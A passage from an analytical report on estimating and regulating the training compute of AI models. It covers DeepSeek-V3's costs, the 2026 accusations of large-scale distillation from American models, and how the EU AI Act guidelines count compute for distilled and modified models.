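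These numbers do not contradict DeepSeek's. In a year, 50,000 chips provide 438 million GPU-hours, and V3's training used 0.6% of that. Patel and colleagues object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out research and the full cost of owning the hardware. They compare it to giving the price of one part as the price of the whole product. For example, they think the figure omits the several months a team spent developing multi-head latent attention, a method that greatly reduces the memory a model needs while answering.

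Their estimate of the fleet is uncertain because it comes from their own tracking of the chip market, not from DeepSeek's accounts. Zhao and colleagues write that the network they built for V3 could have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" held it to just over 2,000. They are describing one cluster, which doesn't rule out others. Amodei's price of about $1 billion for 50,000 chips doesn't independently support the estimate, because he takes the number of chips from the same reporting and adds that it may not be true.

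Amodei's more useful figure is for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means between $20 million and $50 million, V3 cost between a quarter and a ninth as much. The ratio is approximate because he doesn't specify whether the Sonnet figure covers only the final run. Amodei argues that the difference is roughly what one should expect. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and he considers V3 a weaker model, by about a factor of two in cost, so a model about eight times cheaper would be on trend. Amodei has an interest in making DeepSeek look unexceptional, since he runs a competitor and wrote the essay to defend American chip export controls. But his figure is also far below the billions that American companies are popularly thought to spend on a single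 model of this kind.

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Rental value of the chips for V3's final training |
| $294,000 | *DeepSeek-R1* | The same for turning V3-Base into R1 |
| About $1 million | Epoch AI | An earlier outside estimate of R1's additional training |
| A few tens of millions | Amodei | Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
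| Over $500 million | Patel and colleagues | DeepSeek's spending on hardware over its history |
| About $1 billion | Amodei | Price of the 50,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly had |
| About $1.6 billion, plus $944 million | Patel and colleagues | DeepSeek's servers, and the cost of operating them |

Only the figures in the second and third rows measure the same thing. The table doesn't include the cost of developing V3 together with its share of the research. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for V3 that range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Such a wide range is unsurprising, since deciding which research to include leaves so much room for judgement.

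More recent figures are no easier to compare. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists V3's $5.576 million in the same cost column as about $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1 and $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, a model from another Chinese company. The MiniMax figure covers only three weeks of RL on an existing model, and the table labels it that way. The table lists 2.1 million GPU-hours for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss but no price. GPU-hours are better for comparison than dollars because they don't depend on an assumed rental price, but a developer still has to decide which hours to include.

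News coverage of DeepSeek has since turned to what its models cost to use. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026), a research firm found that one version of V4 was more than 100 times cheaper to run on benchmark tests than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This is little evidence of what V4 cost to train, since a model that was expensive to train can be cheap to run. AsiaOne also reports that DeepSeek is preparing for a possible stock market listing. A listing would normally require audited accounts, which could replace the guesses about DeepSeek's total spending but might not break it down by model.

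### V3's use of other models' outputs

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes how V3 learned from other models. Post-training used 1.5 million examples. For maths, code and logic puzzles, an internal version of R1 produced answers that were accurate but too long and poorly formatted. DeepSeek used them to train specialised models that produced more concise solutions, and kept the best solutions for training V3. An older DeepSeek model, V2.5, generated the examples for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and people checked them.

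DeepSeek used V2.5 to test the value of the reasoning examples. The model's score rose from 74.6% to 83.2% on MATH-500 and from 31.1% to 37.4% on LiveCodeBench, while its answers to the maths problems became about twice as long.

The cost table lists 5,000 GPU-hours for all of V3's post-training. DeepSeek later reported 147,000 GPU-hours for R1. If the version of R1 that supplied the answers took anywhere near that many, V3's total can hardly include training it. R1's reported cost also excludes the cost of training V3.

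It is less clear whether DeepSeek also used outputs from other companies' models. Patel and colleagues wrote that some of its data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, but gave no evidence alongside the claim. Amodei declined to take a position. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek has denied that R1's success depended on training on competitors' outputs. DeepSeek has also acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3-Base probably contained some AI-generated text. By 2024, the same was probably true of any model trained on the web. It is unknown how much AI-generated text V3-Base was trained on, or how much it helped.

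Even if DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, the $5.6 million figure could still be correct. Training on a trillion tokens takes the same number of operations whether a person or a competitor's model wrote them. For the same reason, the checks that support DeepSeek's GPU-hour figure cannot show where V3's abilities came from.

### Which costs belong to a model

There is no agreed standard for which costs and operations to attribute to a model. The industry's proposal is the 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. These companies would have to do the counting and might be subject to the thresholds.

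The Forum would count the operations used to train the final model and exclude discarded versions and branches, reasoning that the final model does not explicitly include information from them. It would also exclude calculations that developers repeat only to save memory. It would count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. Using 8-bit arithmetic made V3 cheaper to train but did not reduce the number of operations, so the same efficiency gain can take a model below a threshold set in dollars without changing whether it meets one set in compute.

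Developers could calculate the total either from the model's design or by multiplying the time the chips ran by their peak speed. The Forum calls the first method more precise but considers both valid, at least for an initial assessment. V3 would fall below the EU threshold by the first method, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 or 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but above it by the second, which gives about 1.4 × 10^25 using the 8-bit peak speed in Epoch AI's essay. The second result is higher because the method assumes that the chips never waited for data. The Forum also accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. The 6 × P × D formula would not qualify for V3, because its result is 11% below DeepSeek's own count.

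The Forum's principles don't mention distillation or synthetic data, but they require developers to add up the compute of separately trained models that they later combine and train together. Models that only work side by side, such as a chatbot and a safety filter, are counted separately. A teacher model that only generates text for a student is not trained together with it, so its compute would presumably not count toward the student's total. Epoch AI also leaves synthetic data out of its estimates of training compute.

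Other researchers have proposed the opposite default of counting everything that led to the final system, including experiments, abandoned runs and the models that produced training data.

| Part of V3's development | Forum's guidance | Everything upstream | Known size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training | Counts | Counts | 3.3 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Ablation experiments and discarded versions | Do not count | Count | At least 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
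| The R1 model that supplied reasoning examples | Not mentioned | Counts | Perhaps 147,000 GPU-hours |
| V2.5, which wrote other examples | Not mentioned | Counts | Not in V3's figures |

The broader count could easily have put V3 over the EU threshold. At the rate DeepSeek achieved in pre-training, the additional 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP needed to reach it would take about 5.4 million GPU-hours. The 10,000 H800 chips that Patel and colleagues attribute to DeepSeek could provide that in a little over three weeks. That is not much computing time for a model that took many months to develop, though nobody outside the company knows how much of its research served V3.

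Counting all upstream compute makes the total harder to manipulate. Under a narrow rule, a developer could train a huge model, use it to write training data for a smaller one, then discard the huge model and report only the smaller one's compute. It could also label much of its training as an experiment.

But there is no sensible way to assign the lessons from failed runs to one model. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention for V2, used it again in V3 and R1, and published it. Assigning the full research cost to V2 would leave it out of V3's total, even though V3 uses the method. If the full cost were added to every later model, the same experiments would be counted repeatedly, and the company's next small model could exceed a threshold because of research done years before. Dividing the cost requires knowing how many models will eventually use the method, including those of competitors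 who read the paper. The cost of a failed run is even harder to divide because the only result is knowledge of what not to do.

This objection applies much less to data than to knowledge. When a teacher model generates a million solutions and a student model trains on them, the developer knows which model received them and can log the compute used to generate them. A rule could therefore count the operations that produced a model's training data and exclude general research. To cover a developer who discards a huge teacher, the rule would also have to count some of the teacher's own training, which would again have to be divided among its students. The rule also works only if the developer knows where its data came from, so DeepSeek could apply it to the answers from R1 and V2.5 but not to the AI-generated text in V3-Base's web data.

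## The 2026 reports of large-scale distillation from American models

In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that other developers were collecting their models' outputs to train competing models. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but all three companies said this use broke their terms of service.

### What the companies reported

Google and OpenAI both made their reports on 12 February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. The range of questions suggested that someone wanted to reproduce the reasoning of Google's Gemini models in languages other than English. Google does not name any company and says such attempts come from private firms and researchers around the world.

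In a letter to the US House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities of American models, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI said it had seen distillation mostly from China and occasionally from Russia. It also warned that models that copy these abilities often lack the original model's safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and chemistry.

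Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. An exchange is a prompt and the model's answer. All three companies wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and completing multi-step tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

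DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest but had unusual aims. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training text for a reasoning model. In others, it had Claude grade answers against set criteria, as a reward model does in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also collected answers that Chinese censors would accept for politically sensitive questions.

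Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven Chinese companies of distillation. It gives exchange counts for five of them, which add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Main purposes, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million (May to July) | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
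| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) | Reasoning, coding, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | Coding and tool use |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | Cleaning up collected reasoning, grading, hacking skills |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | Improving records of its own users' sessions for training |

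The counts are a rough guide to how much training data the companies obtained. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot kept at least some of these for training. SenseTime, the seventh company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, but Anthropic gives no count for those.

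The counts also depend on how much traffic Anthropic had traced at the time. In June it told two US senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The September count covers an overlapping period and is five times as high. Alibaba may have made many more exchanges in July, or Anthropic may have later traced older traffic to it.

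Zhipu's interest in hacking is the most relevant to regulators, because compute thresholds are meant to flag models with dangerous abilities. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu turned public data on software flaws into hacking challenges. It used Claude mainly to grade the solutions, which it got from another American company's best model.

### The replies, and who holds the evidence

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed covered them. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Tian is a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic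 accused three months after the article appeared.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of "stealing proprietary US technology". The accusation centred on the company's new model, Kimi K3, and US officials said that Moonshot had distilled models including Anthropic's Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied in July that Fable 5 had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI experts also found the accusation unsupported, and some called it political.

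Xian's dates make Fable 5 an unlikely teacher for K3, but they don't rule out older models. Anthropic's September report attributes Moonshot's exchanges to a campaign against its Opus models, which were available earlier.

At a meeting in July, Chinese officials also defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique, and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. This account comes from an unnamed US official in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation.

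Outsiders cannot check most of the accusations, because the American companies hold the account and network records behind them. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Some independent evidence shows that the practice exists, but it does not confirm campaigns of millions of exchanges. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents, many of which describe the practice openly. In one paper from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to make 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on them. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. An earlier Reuters review, published in The Citizen as *Chinese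 military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, found similar work at institutions linked to China's military.

The accusers also have money at stake. They charge for their best models, while many Chinese competitors' models can be used without a subscription. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and argued in its February report that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. The dispute with Alibaba came as Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market, though it's not obvious that the accusation helped the listing. Investors might wonder how long a company can keep a lead that others can copy, but an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) thought copying could prove Claude's value as the original.

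### How much distillation explains

The reports give the number of exchanges but don't measure how much the student models improved. Measuring that would require training the same base model with and without Claude's outputs, much as DeepSeek did with R1's outputs, and only the accused companies could do this with their own models. Anthropic says it found large gains in its research from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no scores.

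Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and says that this clearly helps them (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). But she thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up, and says that public information is not enough to tell how much it matters. Distillation mainly supplies training data, and a developer still needs chips, algorithms and skilled people. Toner also stresses that Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative". She testified in April, before Anthropic published its larger counts.

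Others give distillation more weight. The US official who described the July meeting told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, telling Reuters it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Just Security makes the weaker claim that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", which Toner would probably accept.

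Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, is among the more sceptical. His response to the February report, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects), calls the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Lambert thinks Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges could have meaningfully improved their models, but doubts that they were crucial. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and says that Chinese progress would not slow much without distillation.

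Both base their case largely on RL. A teacher's answers are most useful early in post-training, when they show the student what good reasoning looks like. After that, the student has to improve through its own attempts, which takes a lot of compute and good automatic checks. A competitor's model cannot do this part for it. The Zyphra essay adds that the early stage isn't strictly necessary, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without any examples. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert observes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and expects distillation to matter less as developers do more RL.

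The argument is convincing for large models whose developers can afford a lot of RL, but less so for small ones, since DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model improved far more from training on R1's solutions than from RL. Lambert considered DeepSeek's use of Claude for RL too small to matter, but Anthropic's September count for DeepSeek is about 80 times its February count. Part of the September count may have been customer traffic.

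Sceptics also point out that distillation has substitutes. American developers pay human experts to write solutions, and according to the Zyphra essay there is no reason why Chinese companies could not do the same, though distillation is much cheaper. The blog Interconnected predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies without the data of a large technology group. This may well be right about China's progress over several years. But a regulator deciding whether a particular model needs oversight needs to know how capable the model is now. If some of that capability came from Claude, it makes no difference that the developer could have paid people to provide the same data.

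### The compute behind 16 million exchanges

Anthropic does not publish the size of its models or the length of the exchanges, so any estimate of the compute needs assumptions. Suppose the teacher has 100 billion active parameters, uses two operations per parameter for each token, and wrote 2,000 tokens in each of the 16 million exchanges:

16 × 10^6 × 2,000 = 3.2 × 10^10 tokens

2 × (100 × 10^9) × (3.2 × 10^10) = 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP

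This is 0.064% of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Training a student model with 30 billion active parameters once on all of the text would take another 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP, bringing the total to about 0.12% of the threshold.

The exchanges may have been longer, since coding and tool use produce a lot of text. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table uses the higher figure for the February total and, separately, for Alibaba's exchanges, with the same teacher model.

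| Exchanges | Tokens per exchange | FLOP to generate | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million (February total) | 2,000 | 6.4 × 10^21 | 0.06% |
| 16 million (February total) | 25,000 | 8 × 10^22 | 0.8% |
| 151 million (Alibaba, September) | 2,000 | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| 151 million (Alibaba, September) | 25,000 | 7.6 × 10^23 | 7.6% |

These figures leave out the compute Claude used to read the prompts, which could be several times larger than the first estimate if the prompts included long files of code. A larger teacher would also raise the figures. If the teacher had a trillion active parameters, the last row would come to 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to take a model already close to the threshold over it. But that requires extreme assumptions about both the teacher and the exchanges, and it assigns all of Alibaba's exchanges to one model, although Anthropic says they helped train three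 versions of Qwen.

On the original assumptions, counting the compute used to generate teacher outputs would add little to the student model's total. DeepSeek-V3's own training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To reach 10^25 FLOP by adding exchanges of 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek would have needed about 17 billion of them, roughly a thousand times the number in Anthropic's February report.

The amount of text is still large for post-training. Even the lowest estimate, 32 billion tokens, is more than the 20 billion that Lambert's team used to fine-tune Olmo 3 on worked examples. The compute is small because it excludes training Claude, which took much more.

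The compute count would also be hard to verify. The teacher's answers come from chips that serve Anthropic, so the cloud companies that Heim and Koessler rely on for verification would see only the student's training. The student's developer doesn't know the teacher's size, so it can only guess how much compute the answers took. If it obtained them through fraudulent accounts, it also has a good reason not to report them.

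## How the EU AI Act counts the compute behind a distilled model

Under EU rules, the compute a teacher uses to generate training data usually counts toward the student's total, but the compute used to train the teacher does not. A student can therefore stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold even if its teacher is far above it. The AI Act is vague on this point, and at least one law firm's summary gives the opposite answer.

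### From the Act to the guidelines

Article 51 of the Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The article does not define what this amount includes. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes the computation used for any activity "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". It gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples, but not distillation.

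The practical rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They apply to providers, the Act's term for companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the EU market under their own name. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

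The official copy of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. These dates are probably mistakes rather than signs of a revision, because the firm's description matches the 2025 text, which the Commission still offered on its website in late August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly postponed and simplified other duties. None of the changes that Mayer Brown lists affects how providers count compute.

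### What counts and what does not

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To find out whether a model crosses 10^25 FLOP, the provider has to calculate a broader cumulative figure, which includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. On the annex's wording, that compute does not count toward the 10^23 FLOP threshold that indicates a general-purpose model.

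The general rule for the cumulative figure is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The annex gives examples of what to include and leave out.

| Compute used for | Counts toward 10^25? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's own parameters | Yes | It contributes directly |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded answers | Yes | The developer needed the full set to select the best |
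| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges or starts from | Yes | None given |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Training a parent model (a teacher) used in distillation | No | None given |
| Training reward models and similar helpers | No | None given |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) | No | They do not improve the model |
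| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They help only through the lessons people learn |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | None given |

The Commission counts two of the three terms in Apple's formula for distillation compute, training the student and running the teacher, but not training the teacher. Running the teacher presumably counts even when the teacher generates no text and only supplies probabilities, as in on-policy distillation. The annex discusses only generated data, but the general rule is broad enough to cover this case, and the exclusion for parent models applies only to training them.

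There is a good reason to count the compute used to generate data. Erben and colleagues point out that some newer training methods rely heavily on inference-style computation, in which a model produces outputs to learn from. Their example is self-play, in which systems such as AlphaZero learn by playing games against themselves. Counting only parameter updates would greatly understate the compute used to train such a system.

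Erben and colleagues recommended an "inclusionary-by-default" rule, which counts all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates and allows specific exclusions based on clear criteria. The Commission's annex has the same structure, but its default is broader and it has exclusions without stated criteria. The most important of these is the exclusion for teacher models.

DeepSeek-V3 stays at about a third of the threshold under these rules. Its ablation experiments do not count, and neither does training the version of R1 that supplied reasoning examples. The compute used to generate those examples counts but adds little. Suppose a teacher as large as V3 made ten attempts at each of the 1.5 million examples, at 5,400 tokens per attempt. That would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of the compute used to train V3.

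### Whether training the teacher counts

According to the law-firm blog post *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), companies should count the compute of the original model, "not just the compute power used in the distillation or quantization". Quantization means storing a model's parameters with less precision so that it takes fewer resources to run. The post concludes that a smaller variant is still a general-purpose model if the original met the test for one.

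The annex contradicts this for distillation. Paragraph 122 lists "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" among the items a provider need not include. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, which helps companies apply the Act, repeats this in its published answers. The compute used to generate non-public synthetic data counts, but the compute used to train the model that generated it "does not need to be included".

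The law firm's conclusion is easier to defend for quantization, because a quantized model keeps the original's parameters and, under paragraph 121, the compute used to train any parameters a model takes over counts towards its total. The conclusion may also be right for some variants that a company distils from its own models.

The blog post's mistake matters less for the 10^23 FLOP threshold it was discussing. That threshold is only an indication that a model is general-purpose, and a model below it still qualifies if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Small models can also exceed the threshold even if the teacher's compute isn't counted. One of the European Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters, but training it on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

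The Commission doesn't explain why it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, even though its general rule seems to include it. The likely reasons are practical: developers often cannot find out how much compute a closed teacher used, and adding it to every student's total would subject small companies to the rules.

Similar reasons could explain why reward models are excluded. A developer may use one reward model to train several language models, and often builds it from a copy of an existing language model. Counting all the compute used to create the reward model could mean counting the same pre-training twice.

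These are reasonable grounds for an administrable rule, but the exclusion makes the count a worse guide to capability.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A teacher model with 200 billion active parameters generated 10 trillion of those tokens, and the company used all of the teacher's output. Training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold.

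Training the student: 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Generating the data: 2 × (200 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

| Counting rule | Total, in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates only | 2.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Commission's rule, if the synthetic data is public | 2.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Commission's rule, if the synthetic data is private | 6.7 × 10^24 | No |
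| Adding a tenth of the teacher's training, if it has ten students | 1.17 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Adding all of the teacher's training | 5.67 × 10^25 | Yes |

The student exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if at least part of the teacher's training compute counts toward its total. If that compute were divided equally among the teacher's students, this student would stay above the threshold until the teacher had 16 students. Under the Commission's rule, the student's provider has only the basic duties for general-purpose models, unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

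The result depends on what share of the teacher's answers the company discards. If it had discarded half, the teacher would have generated 20 trillion tokens, using 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total would have been 1.07 × 10^25. The student would then be above the threshold, even though its own training was the same. Discarding about 45% is enough to cross the threshold. Developers who generate difficult reasoning data often discard far more than that, though rarely from such a large set.

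Publishing the data, by contrast, takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP off the total without changing the student. The Commission's reason for excluding public data makes sense for a developer who collects text from the web and can't tell which of it a model wrote, but much less sense for a company that generated the data itself. The annex treats both cases the same and does not define "publicly accessible". Few companies would give competitors 10 trillion tokens of good training data just to stay below a threshold, but one that already releases its datasets would get the reduction without changing what it does.

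### When one company owns both models

In paragraph 23 of the guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as beginning with its large pre-training run and including all later development by the same provider, even after release. This complicates the compute count for a company that distils its own models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, would be one model, because DeepSeek built both from V3-Base. The Commission says it chose this broad definition for legal certainty, since it is currently hard to say when an update is large enough to make a new model.

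The paragraph mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model ends, but does not specify when a student is a version of its teacher. If a company removes parts of a teacher's network and retrains the rest on the teacher's outputs, the student clearly builds on the teacher's pre-training. The student in the example was trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. That looks like a separate large pre-training run, which would make the student a new model even if the same company owned the teacher. A small student trained from scratch only on its teacher's outputs could count as either a new model or a version of its teacher.

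Under paragraph 122, the exclusion for a parent model's training applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Read literally, this could let a company that trains a model on that model's own earlier outputs leave out most of its training. The Commission is very unlikely to mean this, because it also requires providers to count everything that directly updates a model's parameters. The phrase more likely means that providers don't have to count the same training twice.

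If a student counts as a version of its teacher, its compute does not have to be counted separately. The teacher's 5 × 10^25 FLOP already puts the model in the systemic-risk category, and the provider's duties cover every version. If a different company trained an identical student on the same data, the student's total would be 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP and those duties would not apply.

This difference is partly justified. A company that owns both models has the figures for both and must already assess the teacher's risks, so covering the student takes relatively little extra work. But a student made by an outside developer is probably the greater concern for a regulator, because that developer may know nothing about the teacher's safety testing and has no duty to do similar testing.

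The broad definition can also help providers. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission accepts that this grace period may also cover a later release that comes from the same pre-training run as one of those models.

### Modifying another company's model

Many distilled models start from another company's open-weight model, as DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B did. The guidelines have a separate test for whether a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. This test applies to the model the student starts from, not to the teacher, because only collecting answers from a teacher such as Claude does not modify it.

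Anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, they compare the modification's compute with a third of the relevant threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

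The European Commission made the test relative because training a large model on a given amount of text takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed limit would have allowed companies to change small models far more than large ones. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third limit as high enough to leave out most fine-tuning.

The one-third limit does not cover DeepSeek's distillation of Qwen. Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of which is about 1.2 × 10^24. Training it on R1's answers took about 2 × 10^21, so DeepSeek could have used nearly 600 times as much compute without reaching the limit. Yet the distilled model solved nearly three times as many AIME problems as Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. That is a significant change in capability by ordinary standards, at least in mathematics.

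The one-third test works if large changes in ability require large amounts of compute, but distillation can produce such changes with little compute. The Commission could still treat a developer who modifies a model this way as a provider, even below the one-third limit, because the legal question is whether the model changed significantly and the compute figure is only an indication. Few developers who relied on the figure would expect this. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit and describes it as forward-looking, since companies may come to use more compute for modifications.

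A smaller gap appears just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold, because the compute used to train the inherited parameters counts. But the second company would not normally be the provider, because it added less than a third of the original compute. The first company's model remains below the threshold, and that company did not make the modification. The same can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

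When a company becomes a provider by modifying a model, its documentation duties cover only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified model has it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties.

### Estimating compute for someone else's teacher

Providers must estimate a model's cumulative compute before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, they must keep monitoring the total and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it has passed or will pass the threshold. The provider of a distilled model therefore has to decide early how much synthetic data to generate, or track the total compute as the data accumulates.

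The European Commission accepts any method of estimation, as long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. This margin is much looser than the 5% in the Frontier Model Forum's guidance. A model estimated in good faith at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, might have taken 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it. The student in the worked example would stay below the threshold even if its true figure were 30% higher than the estimate, because that would raise it from 6.7 × 10^24 to only 8.7 × 10^24.

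The 30% margin is generous for a developer's own training, because the developer knows the number of parameters and tokens. When the teacher is a rival's closed model, the developer may not be able to estimate the total even to within 30%, because the total depends heavily on the teacher's undisclosed size.

| Teacher's active parameters | Generating 10 trillion tokens | Student's total |
|---|---|---|
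| 100 billion | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 200 billion | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 365 billion | 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 500 billion | 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP |

A developer could estimate the teacher's size from its price and speed, but a company may set a price for many reasons, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The one-third test has substitute values for companies that cannot find out the original model's compute, but the annex has no such values for the teacher's compute. A standard figure for the compute per token of closed models would fill this gap, with some loss of accuracy.

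The problem is less urgent at the scale of the campaigns Anthropic reported, where generating the answers took, on most assumptions, less than 1% of the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. It would matter for a model trained mostly on another company's synthetic data, or for one already close to the threshold.

Developers can also object that they cannot isolate the compute used to generate synthetic data, even when the data comes from their own models. The same chips may run a customer chatbot in the morning and generate training data in the afternoon. A company may save its chatbot's answers to customers and decide months later to train on some of them. It may also use the same synthetic data for several models.

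The objection is strong against a count based on chip time but weaker against one based on tokens. To count by tokens, the developer can divide the number of tokens in the dataset by the share of answers it kept, then multiply by two operations per active parameter of the teacher model. This requires a record of how much it discarded, but not of what each chip was used for. Answers first written for customers would seem to count as well, since the test is whether the model trained on the data. The annex has no provision for dividing the compute when several models share a dataset, so each would presumably count all of it.

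### Checking the declared figures

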